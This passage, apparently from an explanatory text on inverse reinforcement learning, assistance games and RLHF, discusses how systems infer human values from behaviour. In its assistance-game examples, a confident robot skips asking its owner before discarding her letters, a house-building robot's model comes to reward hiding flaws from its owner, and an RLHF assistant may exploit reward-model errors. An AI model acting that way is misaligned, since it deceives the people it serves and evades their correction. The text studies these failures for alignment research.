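Economists had been using this mathematics for decades. Daniel McFadden's 1973 model of one-off choices, such as how to travel to work, uses the same formula, called *multinomial logit*, and John Rust extended it in 1987 to choices with long-term consequences. Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that maximum-entropy IRL and the economists' dynamic models are nearly equivalent.

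Bayesian IRL and the economic model differ over what the noise means. In Bayesian IRL, Leila's trips on route B are mistakes. In the economic model, she picks the best route every day, but for reasons the analyst can't see, perhaps because she takes her son to school on Fridays. Both models predict that she takes route A 80% of the time, but an assistant should help her differently depending on which is right. An assistant that treated route B as a mistake would try to steer her back to route A on the one day she needed to pass the school.

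The two fields also use the reward function for different purposes. Economists use it to predict what people would do under a policy that nobody has tried. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so past data alone reveal little about what a lower tax would do. A 2022 study used Danish car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then simulated alternative taxes. It found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

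Machine-learning researchers mostly want to train programs that behave well in new conditions. In a 2018 experiment that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk and then disabled two of its legs. The ant failed completely with a method whose reward depended on how the original body worked, but it learned a new way to crawl with a method that tried to separate the goal from the body. Separating them requires extra assumptions, and if those are wrong, a self-driving car that learned its rewards in a city may drive badly in the countryside.

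### Learning routes in Google Maps

The largest published application is *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). Google's researchers modeled the road network in Google Maps as a decision process with 200 million states, and used de-identified records of trips people had made with navigation switched on. Each stretch of road had features such as predicted travel time, length, surface and speed limit. According to Rawat and Rust, the reward function had 360 million parameters and the data covered 110 million trips.

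The researchers chose to learn a reward function rather than a policy because a policy would need separate instructions for each destination, whereas a reward function gives each stretch of road one score that applies to every destination. Google can calculate these scores in advance, and an ordinary route-finding program can then use them to find the best path when someone asks for directions.

To make the training computationally feasible, they divided the world into regions and learned a separate reward function for each. They also applied the noisy model of choice only to the first few turns away from the recorded route. Beyond that, they assumed the driver would follow the best remaining path, which takes far less computation to find.

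The measure of success was how often the recommended route exactly matched the one a traveller took. Worldwide, the fastest route matched 38.9% of car trips. Adding hand-designed penalties raised this to 42.8%, and the learned rewards raised it to 49.6%. The paper reports relative gains over the existing method of 15.9% for cars and 24.1% for two-wheelers, and summarises them as a 16–24% improvement "at a global scale". But its table has no worldwide data for two-wheelers, so only the 15.9% figure is clearly global. The gain for cars was smaller on a more forgiving measure, the overlap between recommended and actual routes, which rose from 69.1% to 72.1%.

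The form of the reward function mattered more than the algorithm. In tests on a smaller set of cities, the new algorithm matched 45.5% of car trips with the simplest reward function and 50.3% with the richest. Two older algorithms that also model noisy choices came within half a percentage point of the new one with the richest function.

This is good evidence that IRL can work on a very large scale, but the setting suits it unusually well because roads stay much the same from day to day and almost all travellers want to reach a destination. The study doesn't show that travellers were happier with their routes, and many of them were presumably following Google's own directions when they produced the data. The method also learned one reward function per region, so it represents what drivers in an area tend to do and leaves out individual reasons, such as Leila's for avoiding a particular junction.

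### Assistance games

In all these examples, the system watches and the person ignores it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out two problems with using this arrangement for a helpful robot. First, a robot that adopted its owner's reward function would try to get coffee for itself in the morning instead of for her. Second, quietly making a cup is a poor way to teach the robot how to do it. If she wanted the robot to learn, she would show it where she keeps the spare beans, and it would ask what the steam button does.

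Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed treating this as a two-player game, now often called an *assistance game*. At each step, the human and the robot both act and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the current situation, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ represents what the human cares about. She knows θ but the robot doesn't, so it starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these as it watches her. Because they share a reward, the robot has a reason to learn θ and she has a reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an optimal pair of strategies exists in which both players need to consider only the current situation and the robot's beliefs about θ, which makes the game much easier to solve than most games with hidden information.

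Their example involves office supplies. A person makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot learns only that she prefers staples. If it began by treating every possible preference as equally likely, it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth 1.00, but the robot concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own work is worth 0.02 less, but the robot's is worth 4.1 more. An expert demonstration is therefore not always the best way to teach a robot, even one that expects an expert demonstration.

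*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes a study in which an inverse reinforcement learning program estimated rewards better from people who were trying to show a task than from people who were just doing it. However, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that someone who wants to teach a robot optimally has to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task, so a plain demonstration may be easier.

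### Why an uncertain machine should ask

Assistance games interest safety researchers because they give a machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose a household robot is 60% sure its owner wants it to throw out a box of old letters. Throwing them out is worth 10 if she does and −10 if she doesn't. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot asks first, and leaves the box alone when she says no, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does better by letting her stop it, although nobody has programmed it to obey. Asking would still be worthwhile if it took a little of her time.

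The robot's incentive to ask weakens as it becomes more confident. At 95%, acting is worth 9 and asking 9.5. If the owner gives the wrong answer one time in ten, asking is worth only 8.5, so the robot throws the letters out without consulting her. In this example, asking is better only while her chance of error is lower than the robot's. That seems reasonable if the robot's 95% is accurate, but if it has misread her, it will act without asking her in the cases where she most needs to be heard.

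### When the person plays a different game

The optimal strategies in the original paper assume that the human and the robot can coordinate perfectly before the game starts. Real people don't coordinate with their machines this way, and they aren't perfectly rational. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) instead models a noisily rational human who takes the robot's beliefs into account when she acts. In the paper's simulated kitchen, she wants soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad. She waits instead of chopping spinach. A robot that takes her actions literally doesn't work out what she is making. A robot that expects her actions to be informative infers that she wants soup, because she would have chopped the spinach if she wanted salad.

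With four possible recipes, the pair made the right meal this often:

| Simulated person | Ordinary IRL | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| Very noisy (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Less noisy (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| Fairly reliable (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

These people were simulated, and they followed the same rule that the robot used to interpret them. The 97% shows how much cooperation could help if real people behaved that way, which the study didn't test. Fisac and colleagues also note that more than one convention can work. If pressing a blue button could mean either "fetch the blue object" or "fetch the red one", the person and the robot have to settle on the same reading. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve such games. Their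 method also works without assuming that the human is rational, though the robot still needs some account of how the person chooses. In their larger problems, the simulated humans still taught the robot.

People's random mistakes are easier to handle than their systematic ones, because random mistakes average out over many choices. Suppose someone is stuck on a puzzle that she can't solve without a hint, and a robot knows the answer. If the robot assumes she always plays the best strategy, it must treat her as able to solve the puzzle. When she gives up, it concludes that she didn't want to solve it, and if giving a hint has any downside, it never offers one.

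The same fault can reward deception. Suppose a robot builds houses for an owner. When it works openly, four in five are flawless and she rejects the rest. When it hides the flaws, she accepts every house because she can't see them. If the robot assumes she chooses optimally, it treats each acceptance as evidence that she doesn't mind hidden flaws, since an owner who minded would reject the houses that had them. The robot might even predict correctly that she will be fooled and still draw the wrong conclusion, because it interprets her choices by a fixed rule that ignores what it knows about her.

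I think this objection is decisive against the simplest version of the game but not against the basic idea, because a shared but partly unknown reward doesn't require the human to be ideal. The robot does need a realistic model of her, including what she can see and what she knows, and that is much harder to supply than a value for β.

### Learning what a named value means

A reward function learned from journeys gives each road a score but doesn't identify what is good about it. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) tried to learn rewards tied to named values. Their method takes a list of values as given, so it begins after the identification step in Liscio and colleagues' framework. It first learns what each value means in a particular setting, then how much weight each person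 gives it.

Suppose the values are efficiency and sustainability, and a driver can go through the city centre or take the motorway. The centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability. The motorway is slightly slower but uses much less fuel, so it scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability values the centre at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway at 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. She takes the motorway, even though efficiency matters more to her. Anyone who inferred her priorities from that one choice would probably conclude that she cares more about sustainability.

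The method learns the scores from pairs of routes, each labelled with a number for how much better one route serves a given value than the other. For efficiency, the route through the centre would get about 0.57 against the motorway, where 0.5 means they are equal. A neural network then learns scores that reproduce these numbers. People's choices alone wouldn't be enough at this stage, because if someone always picks the best of three routes, her choices don't show which of the other two is better. Once the network has learned the scores, maximum-entropy IRL adjusts a person's weights until the predicted behaviour matches hers.

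The researchers tested the method in two simulations. In *Firefighters*, an agent in a burning high-rise balances professionalism (good and safe practice) against proximity (saving people almost regardless of the consequences). In *Roadworld*, drivers cross a network of 714 road segments based on part of Shanghai, and give different weights to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. Using the meanings it had learned for the values, the method ranked random pairs of action sequences correctly more than 98% of the time in *Firefighters* and every time in *Roadworld*. In *Firefighters*, it also recovered almost exactly the weight each agent gave the two values.

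These conditions were very favourable. The agents followed the kind of weighted sum that the method assumes, and the comparisons came from the true scores, with no human error. For the second stage, the researchers used each agent's actual policy to calculate how often it would take every action, instead of using a sample of observed behaviour. No one could do this for a real person. The method also assumes that everybody understands a value in roughly the same way, so it would work poorly for the two uHelp communities that meant different things by "fairness". Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested it on real data about sequences of decisions.

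The *Roadworld* result was more revealing. One simulated driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, but the method estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Its predicted routes were still essentially the same as hers, because roads that save time in this network also tend to save fuel, and it ranked 95% of random pairs of routes as she would. The model therefore predicted her driving very well but misrepresented her values by including a concern for the environment that she didn't have. If she bought a car that used less fuel on slow streets, the model might start recommending detours that she would never choose.

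## Why can behaviour mislead a system about values?

To infer values from behaviour, a system needs a model of how people choose, but the standard models don't match how people actually choose. Researchers call this mismatch *misspecification*. A system with a misspecified model can watch someone for weeks and predict most of what she does, yet still misjudge what she cares about.

### The task that Alice left to the last day

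Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last day. Each day she can work, for a reward of −1, or relax, for a reward of 0. Finishing gives her a separate reward, R, which shrinks very slightly with each day of delay and disappears after the deadline. The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans tested what value of R inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would infer from her behaviour. If Alice were perfectly rational, she would do the task on the first day or never, because waiting gains her nothing.

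One version of the program modelled Alice as choosing optimally apart from some unknown amount of random noise. After six days, it gave a very high probability that R was less than 1, meaning that she didn't care enough about the task to do the work. When she finished on the last day, its estimate of R jumped back to roughly where it had started. The program could fit eight days of delay and one day of work only by treating her choices as mostly random, which made them weak evidence about R.

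The other version also allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. This version never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

She could care a good deal about the paper and still wait. Suppose the effort counts as −1, the reward is worth 3.6 and arrives two days after she does the work, and she divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. Working today is then worth −1 + 3.6/3 = 0.2 to her, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 3.6/4 = 0.4, so she waits. She faces the same choice each morning and keeps waiting until the ninth day, when she can't put it off any longer and works because 0.2 is better than nothing. Before discounting, the reward was worth more than three times the effort, but an assistant that used the first program might have stopped reminding her about the paper on day six.

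### What people know, what they can do and what they are working towards

A program can make a similar mistake about someone's knowledge. For example, a woman might travel to a café that has already closed. If the program assumes she knew it was closed, it can't explain the trip by her wish for a drink, so it may infer that she wanted a walk. Steinhardt and Evans also describe someone who takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. He may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. A program that doesn't account for forgetting might also conclude that someone who repeatedly resets her password has resetting passwords as her goal.

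The program may also be wrong about which actions are available to a person. If it assumes that a man could cycle to work when he never learned to ride, it will infer from his daily bus journey that he strongly dislikes cycling. With video, the program first has to work out what counts as an action. If a pilot is attacked in the cockpit and hits back by reflex, the program's designers must decide whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values, because the video doesn't show the mental processes that led to it.

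Long-term plans are hard to infer from behaviour for a more practical reason. Internet companies have short records of huge numbers of people, but seldom a continuous record of one person's life. Opinion polls that question different voters each time have the same limitation. If a candidate's support rises by two points, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her and 4% away. Similarly, two people who behave differently today may have different goals or be at different stages of the same plan. Even years of data about one person can be lopsided. A student's browsing history would show her reading course notes most evenings, but probably not the exam she passed or the internship she got as a result.

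### A wrong model that is right 99% of the time

Suppose a woman does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A program that models her as enjoying boring tasks will predict her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A program that models her actual goal could be right on all 100, but if it also wrongly predicted that she would take three days off, it would be right on only 97. Anyone who chose between the two by accuracy would pick the one that has her values wrong. The error would become obvious if a shortcut to the goal appeared, because the first program would predict that she would ignore it and continue the boring task.

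Real behaviour may contain more clues about a person's goals. A student preparing for an exam concentrates on what the exam covers, so a program that modelled her goal should predict the details of her behaviour better. Steinhardt and Evans consider this reasonable, but they note that researchers once expected language models with built-in grammatical trees to predict text better than models that simply used the preceding words, and they didn't. That precedent looks less discouraging now, since large language models have learned a lot of grammar just by predicting text. With enough data, prediction may well reveal a person's plans.

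A person's behaviour may not reveal their values, even when a system can predict it accurately. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a long-term smoker, Bob, who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse whatever he does. A program that assumes Bob values smoking would predict his behaviour correctly in many situations, including many hypothetical ones. People who know about addiction might still doubt that he values smoking, and they wouldn't want his assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments.

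### Adding false beliefs and temptation to the model

An obvious remedy is to give the program a better model of human choice. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Its simulated person assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, such as whether a noodle shop is open, and updates it as she observes more. She multiplies the value of anything d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures her impatience. With k = 1 and steps of one day, she prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On the thirtieth day, she switches to preferring the immediate $100. A *naive* person doesn't foresee this change, while a *sophisticated* person does and plans around it.

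The setting was a simple map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. A naive diner takes the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. A sophisticated diner takes a longer route to avoid temptation. The program uses the route to estimate the diner's likely tastes, beliefs and impatience together. It inferred from the first diner's route that either her choices were very noisy or she was naive. If she was naive, she must have preferred the café to the doughnuts, but not strongly enough to resist them.

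In another test, the diner ate doughnuts on two trips and went to the café on one. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A version that didn't account for time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's in three experiments. In the first, 120 people were given evidence that the diner liked the café, saw one of the two routes, and rated possible explanations. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the short route and avoiding temptation highest for the long one. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without this background. The three most likely kinds of explanation were the same for the people and the program, and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above time inconsistency for both. In the third, 50 people saw the three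 trips, and 54% judged that the diner preferred the café.

The third result is weaker than it looks, because the paper's margin of error of seven points is wide enough to include an even split, and the usual margin for 50 people who each answer once would be about fourteen. The experiments do show that people readily explain choices by temptation and ignorance, and that many don't assume a person's most frequent choice is her favourite. But the diners were invented, so nobody could check what they really preferred. The researchers also chose in advance which errors the program could infer, so it could not have detected, for example, that a diner was following a friend's bad advice.

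### Which ambiguities can more data remove?

Behaviour can fit several reward functions equally well, even when the system's model of how people choose is correct. A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data could single it out. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) distinguishes three reasons why a reward function may not be identifiable.

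One difficulty is rescaling. Doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each leaves the best choice unchanged, as with Daniel's utilities. This is harmless when ranking one person's options.

Two reward functions can also predict the same behaviour in the environment where researchers observed someone but different behaviour elsewhere. Suppose cake is both the sweetest and the cheapest dessert in a canteen, and Nadia takes it every day. She may care about sweetness or about price. Researchers could find out by watching her in a canteen where cake is expensive. In principle, they could resolve all such ambiguities by observing her in enough different settings.

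Third, nobody knows how well Nadia's choices serve her preferences. Watching her in more situations doesn't necessarily help, because each new choice raises the same question. Even the random variation in someone's choices has more than one explanation. In the economists' model, it comes from reasons that nobody else can see, but a person might instead find some randomness rewarding in itself. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that, with matching settings, the two explanations predict exactly the same behaviour, so no record of Nadia's choices could show which is right.

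### One slice of cake

A single choice is enough to prove the main point about irrationality. Nadia's *planner*, p, is the rule that turns her reward function into behaviour. A planner and a reward function, R, fit her policy, π, if p(R) = π. Suppose she can take cake or fruit, and she takes cake.

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Planner | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
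| She likes cake and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Take the option with the highest reward | Cake |
| She dislikes cake and chooses badly | −1 | 0 | Take the option with the lowest reward | Cake |
| She is indifferent and follows a rule | 0 | 0 | Take cake, whatever the rewards | Cake |

All three explanations fit her choice perfectly, so it isn't evidence for one over the others. The same problem arises for her whole policy, meaning what she would do in every situation. A reward function could give 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward would then reproduce her policy. If the signs are reversed, a planner that always takes the lowest immediate reward will reproduce it too. A planner that simply lists her actions reproduces it whatever the reward function is, so her behaviour alone can't rule any out.

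A system that ignores this could do serious harm. Whatever it does, some reward function fits everything it has observed and makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work on systems that receive corrupted rewards.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When there are too many possible explanations, scientists usually prefer simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this principle could rule out the perverse Nadia. They used *Kolmogorov complexity*, which measures how complicated something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

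If a planner and a reward function fit Nadia's behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The three explanations in the table are all close to this minimum, because each needs only a description of what she does and a few extra lines of code, such as "take the option with the highest reward". A simplicity rule would rank all of them near the top.

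A sensible explanation of Nadia's whole life would probably need a longer program, because it would have to specify what she wants and how far each of her biases pulls her away from it. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would need numbers for many such effects. Under a common form of the simplicity rule, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so an explanation only 20 bits longer would start out about a million times less likely.

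Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this extra length but label it a conjecture. Their case rests on the complexity of human biases, disagreements about what counts as rational, and the long failure to find a simple formula. They have a firmer result about opposites. Any sensible explanation can be turned into its opposite by reversing the sign of every reward and using a planner that reverses the signs back. This adds very little to the program's length, so simplicity can hardly distinguish what Nadia wants from the exact opposite.

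All of this depends on the computer language. An explanation that is short in one language can be long in another, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character "0" and every rival is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number take little code. Researchers have no agreed definition of "reasonable", but this is a weak reason to reject the result, because ordinary programming languages meet the condition and anyone designing a language to favour the sensible explanation would already need to know which explanation that was.

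Counting a program's running time doesn't solve the problem either. Limiting the complexity of the planner or the reward function separately also fails, because each of the perverse explanations has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward function.

### Would unlimited data solve the problem?

Christiano reached a similar view without a formal proof. He imagines a system with unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do, including how she would answer questions, after any possible sequence of observations. The system's task is to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. He calls this the "easy" goal inference problem because it removes all the practical obstacles, but he considers it wide open.

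Christiano argues that if a company only needs a program that drives as well as an expert, it can keep making its model of the expert more accurate. But a perfectly accurate model would reproduce her driving exactly, including her mistakes. To drive better than she does, the program needs a model of her mistakes to separate the behaviour it should keep from the behaviour it should discard. Christiano therefore considers this model the main part of the problem, although researchers usually treat it as a detail and use a simple formula for random noise.

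Engineers can't get a model of human mistakes from ordinary machine learning, because predictive accuracy doesn't determine which behaviour counts as a mistake. A theory of what the brain is "for" might not help either. Christiano's best guess is that the brain optimises for reproductive success, if it optimises anything, and that isn't what people mean when they ask a machine to help them. He also thinks progress in cognitive science may show that the question has no well-defined answer.

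He accepts that simple models of error work in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally. The success of IRL in Google Maps is consistent with this. He doubts that such models work for decisions like how to design a city or run a company, where people agree much less about what a good choice would be.

### Which errors can a system tolerate?

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it helps to know which errors matter. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out mathematically for the standard models, assuming unlimited data. Their stricter standard requires the learned reward function to rank every policy in the same order as the true one. Their weaker standard requires only that the two functions agree on which policies are best.

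| Model the learner assumes | Errors that leave the full ranking correct | Errors that leave the best policies correct |
|---|---|---|
| The person always chooses optimally | None | None |
| Noisy rationality | A wrong value for β, the rationality parameter | Any error, as long as the best action is always the one she is likeliest to take |
| The person also seeks some randomness | A wrong value for how much she seeks it | No simple description |

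Assuming noisy rationality is thus much safer than assuming perfect choices, since it allows for occasional mistakes. But it is safe only if a person's most likely action is the best one. Alice's bias was strong enough to break this condition. On each of the first eight days, she was more likely to relax, even though working would have been better for her.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong *discount rate* (how much less a person values rewards that come later) or a mistake about where her actions lead. Even if the learner gets both right, the reward function it learns may not identify the best policies in a new environment where actions have different consequences.

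These results count any difference in ranking as a failure, however small. At the time, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount rate would give nearly correct results. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) then measured the distance between the learned and true reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where their rankings are reversed. They proved that a tiny error in the discount rate, or in the account of where actions lead, can produce a distance of about 0.5. A tiny change in the observed behaviour can produce a distance close to 1.

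A small error in the discount rate can have a large effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a person values a reward tomorrow at 0.95 of its value today. One possible reward function adds 950 points when she enters the kitchen and subtracts 1,000 when she leaves the next day. She values the later loss at 950, so the two cancel and she behaves as if neither existed. If a system plans with this reward function but a rate of 0.94, it values the loss at only 940, and every visit to the kitchen seems to earn 10 points. If her other rewards are around 1, the system will make sending her to the kitchen its main goal.

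A small change in behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. If Nadia takes cake 50.1% of the time, a noisy-rationality model infers that she slightly prefers cake. At 49.9%, it infers the opposite. The measure of distance ignores how strong a preference is, so this reversal counts as the largest possible error. Nadia would lose little from it if she were almost indifferent, but it would matter more if she had a strong preference that her careless choices barely showed.

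These are worst cases, and the proofs don't show how often they arise. Real people are unlikely to have huge hidden bonuses that cancel out. A designer could exclude reward functions of that kind, but Skalse and Abate warn that she would then have to be sure she hadn't excluded the true one. The findings about discount rates still matter in practice, because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, and Alice doesn't discount at a constant rate. It is not known whether these findings extend to people like her.

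### People who are still learning what they like

IRL usually assumes that the person already knows what she wants and how to get it. But someone who has just joined a film service may try several genres before she discovers she likes thrillers best. A system that assumed her first month of viewing reflected settled tastes would mistake her experiments for preferences.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer could infer about such a person by seeing her choices but not how much she enjoyed them. The answer depends on how she learns. In one model, she is a *no-regret* learner, meaning the average gap in enjoyment between her choices and the best fixed choice shrinks to zero over time. She may try bad films at first, but eventually they make up a negligible share of what she watches.

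An observer can find out which option is best for this learner simply by predicting that she most prefers whatever she chose last. The observer's total loss is then at most slightly larger than her own. But no method can reliably recover how she values the other options. Once she has settled on thrillers, she may never watch another comedy or documentary, so her choices won't show whether she finds comedies almost as good or can't stand them. An assistant would need to know this if no thrillers were available.

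The other model assumes that her estimates of her own tastes become accurate over time and that she chooses by the noisy-rationality rule throughout, so she keeps watching some comedies and documentaries, in proportions that reflect how much she likes them. Suppose she has watched 70 thrillers, 20 comedies and 10 documentaries. With β = 1, a thriller is worth ln(70/20), or about 1.25, more to her than a comedy, and a comedy about 0.69 more than a documentary. Her early experiments distort these figures, but less so as the record grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that averaging her choices in this way recovers the reward values, once the observer has fixed their sum.

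The observer learns more from the second person because she keeps choosing films she likes less, and because the observer knows exactly how her choices depend on her tastes. The calculation also needs a value for β, as it did for Leila's two routes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider two less demanding tests of the second model, in which the observer only has to identify the best option or predict how often the person will choose each one. They conjecture limits on the observer's error in these tests but have not yet proved them.

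### Where could the missing assumptions come from?

One proposal is to learn people's biases from data along with their preferences. But all three explanations of Nadia's cake predict her choice perfectly, so a program that could consider any planner would have no reason to prefer one of them. The program can make progress if researchers first narrow the options, as Evans and colleagues did by allowing only certain biases. Another attempt, which Armstrong and Mindermann describe as promising, starts with a flexible planner set to noisy rationality, then adjusts it to fit a person who makes systematic mistakes. Researchers could also study people's mistakes in tasks where the goal is already known, such as a game that pays them for each point, and apply what they learn elsewhere.

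Both methods depend on assumptions that don't come from the data. The first assumes that people are fairly close to rational, and the second assumes that their mistakes in a game resemble their mistakes in the rest of life. This may be reasonable for someone who puts off small chores, but it is a much bigger assumption about someone choosing a career.

Armstrong and Mindermann prefer to state such assumptions openly. They call them *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One might be that people who immediately regret a choice have probably made a mistake. The impossibility result also applies to human observers, yet people routinely judge what others want and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions.

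A system could also make assumptions about how a person reaches her decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Her opponent has been betting confidently, but she stays in the game. Perhaps she wants the money and trusts the odds, or perhaps she is attracted to him, wants him to win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he will. The two aims are exact opposites for this hand, but either would explain her choice. An observer could tell which aim she had by seeing whether she was relying on the cards or on his manner. But the processes in her brain aren't labelled, so the observer would need some other way to know which one represented the cards.

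Shared assumptions also have limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a problem about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A designer therefore has to decide whose judgements to use. That choice seems manageable in the cake example, since hardly anyone in any culture would believe that Nadia hates cake and always picks what she hates. A few modest assumptions would rule out such absurd explanations, but they wouldn't settle a case like Bob's, where sensible people may disagree about whether his smoking is a mistake.

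The remaining proposal is to use other evidence too, especially what people say. Skalse and Abate suggest combining IRL with other sources of data, and the benefit is obvious in everyday cases. Alice can say that the paper matters to her, and the woman outside the closed café can say that she wanted a drink. But the impossibility result also applies to speech. Christiano's imaginary table already includes everything a person would say, and under a perverse explanation, Nadia says "I like cake" because saying it defeats her aims, like everything else she does. Her words become useful evidence once the system assumes that people mostly try to be truthful about what they want. This is far safer than assuming perfect rationality, but it is still an assumption, and even sincere statements can be misleading. Bob may sincerely say that he is happy to smoke because he is in denial about the risks.

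Some researchers would therefore give most weight to the choices people make after careful thought. Bob might read the medical evidence, talk to people who had quit, and try a month without cigarettes before deciding whether to quit himself. Steinhardt and Evans find it plausible that decisions tend to reflect people's values better when people put more effort into them, but they say it is still difficult to turn this idea into a safe and practical algorithm. Somebody would have to decide how much reflection is enough, and a month without cigarettes might only show what Bob wants during withdrawal.

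## Do ratings of AI answers show what people value?

Developers can ask people to judge an AI system's answers, rather than inferring their values from everyday behaviour. They show someone two answers to the same request and ask which is better. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they use many such choices to train a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then train the assistant to produce answers that the program scores highly. Ratings are more deliberate than habits, so temptation and procrastination affect them less. But choosing an answer is still behaviour, so developers need a model of how people choose.

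### From a choice to a score

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant what to do about a rent increase. Answer A explains the legal limits on increases, while answer B sympathises and suggests talking to the landlord. Rosa, who rates answers for a living, picks A. A *reward model* is a neural network that takes a request, x, and an answer, and produces a single number, r. Researchers usually connect these numbers to choices with the *Bradley–Terry model*:

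P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)))

This is the noisy-rationality formula with two options and β set to 1. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time.

To fit the scores, developers use a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model predicted what a rater did:

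loss = −ln P(the answer the rater chose)

Rosa's choice of A gives a loss of 0.31. If she had chosen B, which the model gave a lower probability, the loss would have been 1.31. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all comparisons. Because the network processes the text of an answer, it can also score answers that nobody has rated.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote sample answers, which the team used to train a starting model. They then ranked between four and nine answers to each request. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, so this was a quick way to collect comparisons. In the last stage, the team trained the assistant to maximise the average of:

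r(x, y) − λ ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here y is the assistant's answer to request x, π(y | x) is the probability that it gives this answer, and π₀(y | x) is the probability under the starting model. The second term penalizes drift away from the starting model, and λ sets the size of the penalty. An answer that has become four times as likely gets a penalty of 1.39λ. Without the penalty, the assistant could drift towards unusual answers that the reward model was not trained to score accurately and scores highly by mistake.

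Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. They started from the fact that the best possible assistant under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ). Rearranging this gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

r(x, y) = λ ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x

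The last term is the same for both answers to a request, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers can therefore put the assistant's probabilities into the loss and train it directly on the comparisons. Each step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest changes when the assistant ranks the pair in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with simpler and more stable training. The method relies on the same choices and assumptions about them, so faults in the ratings affect both methods.

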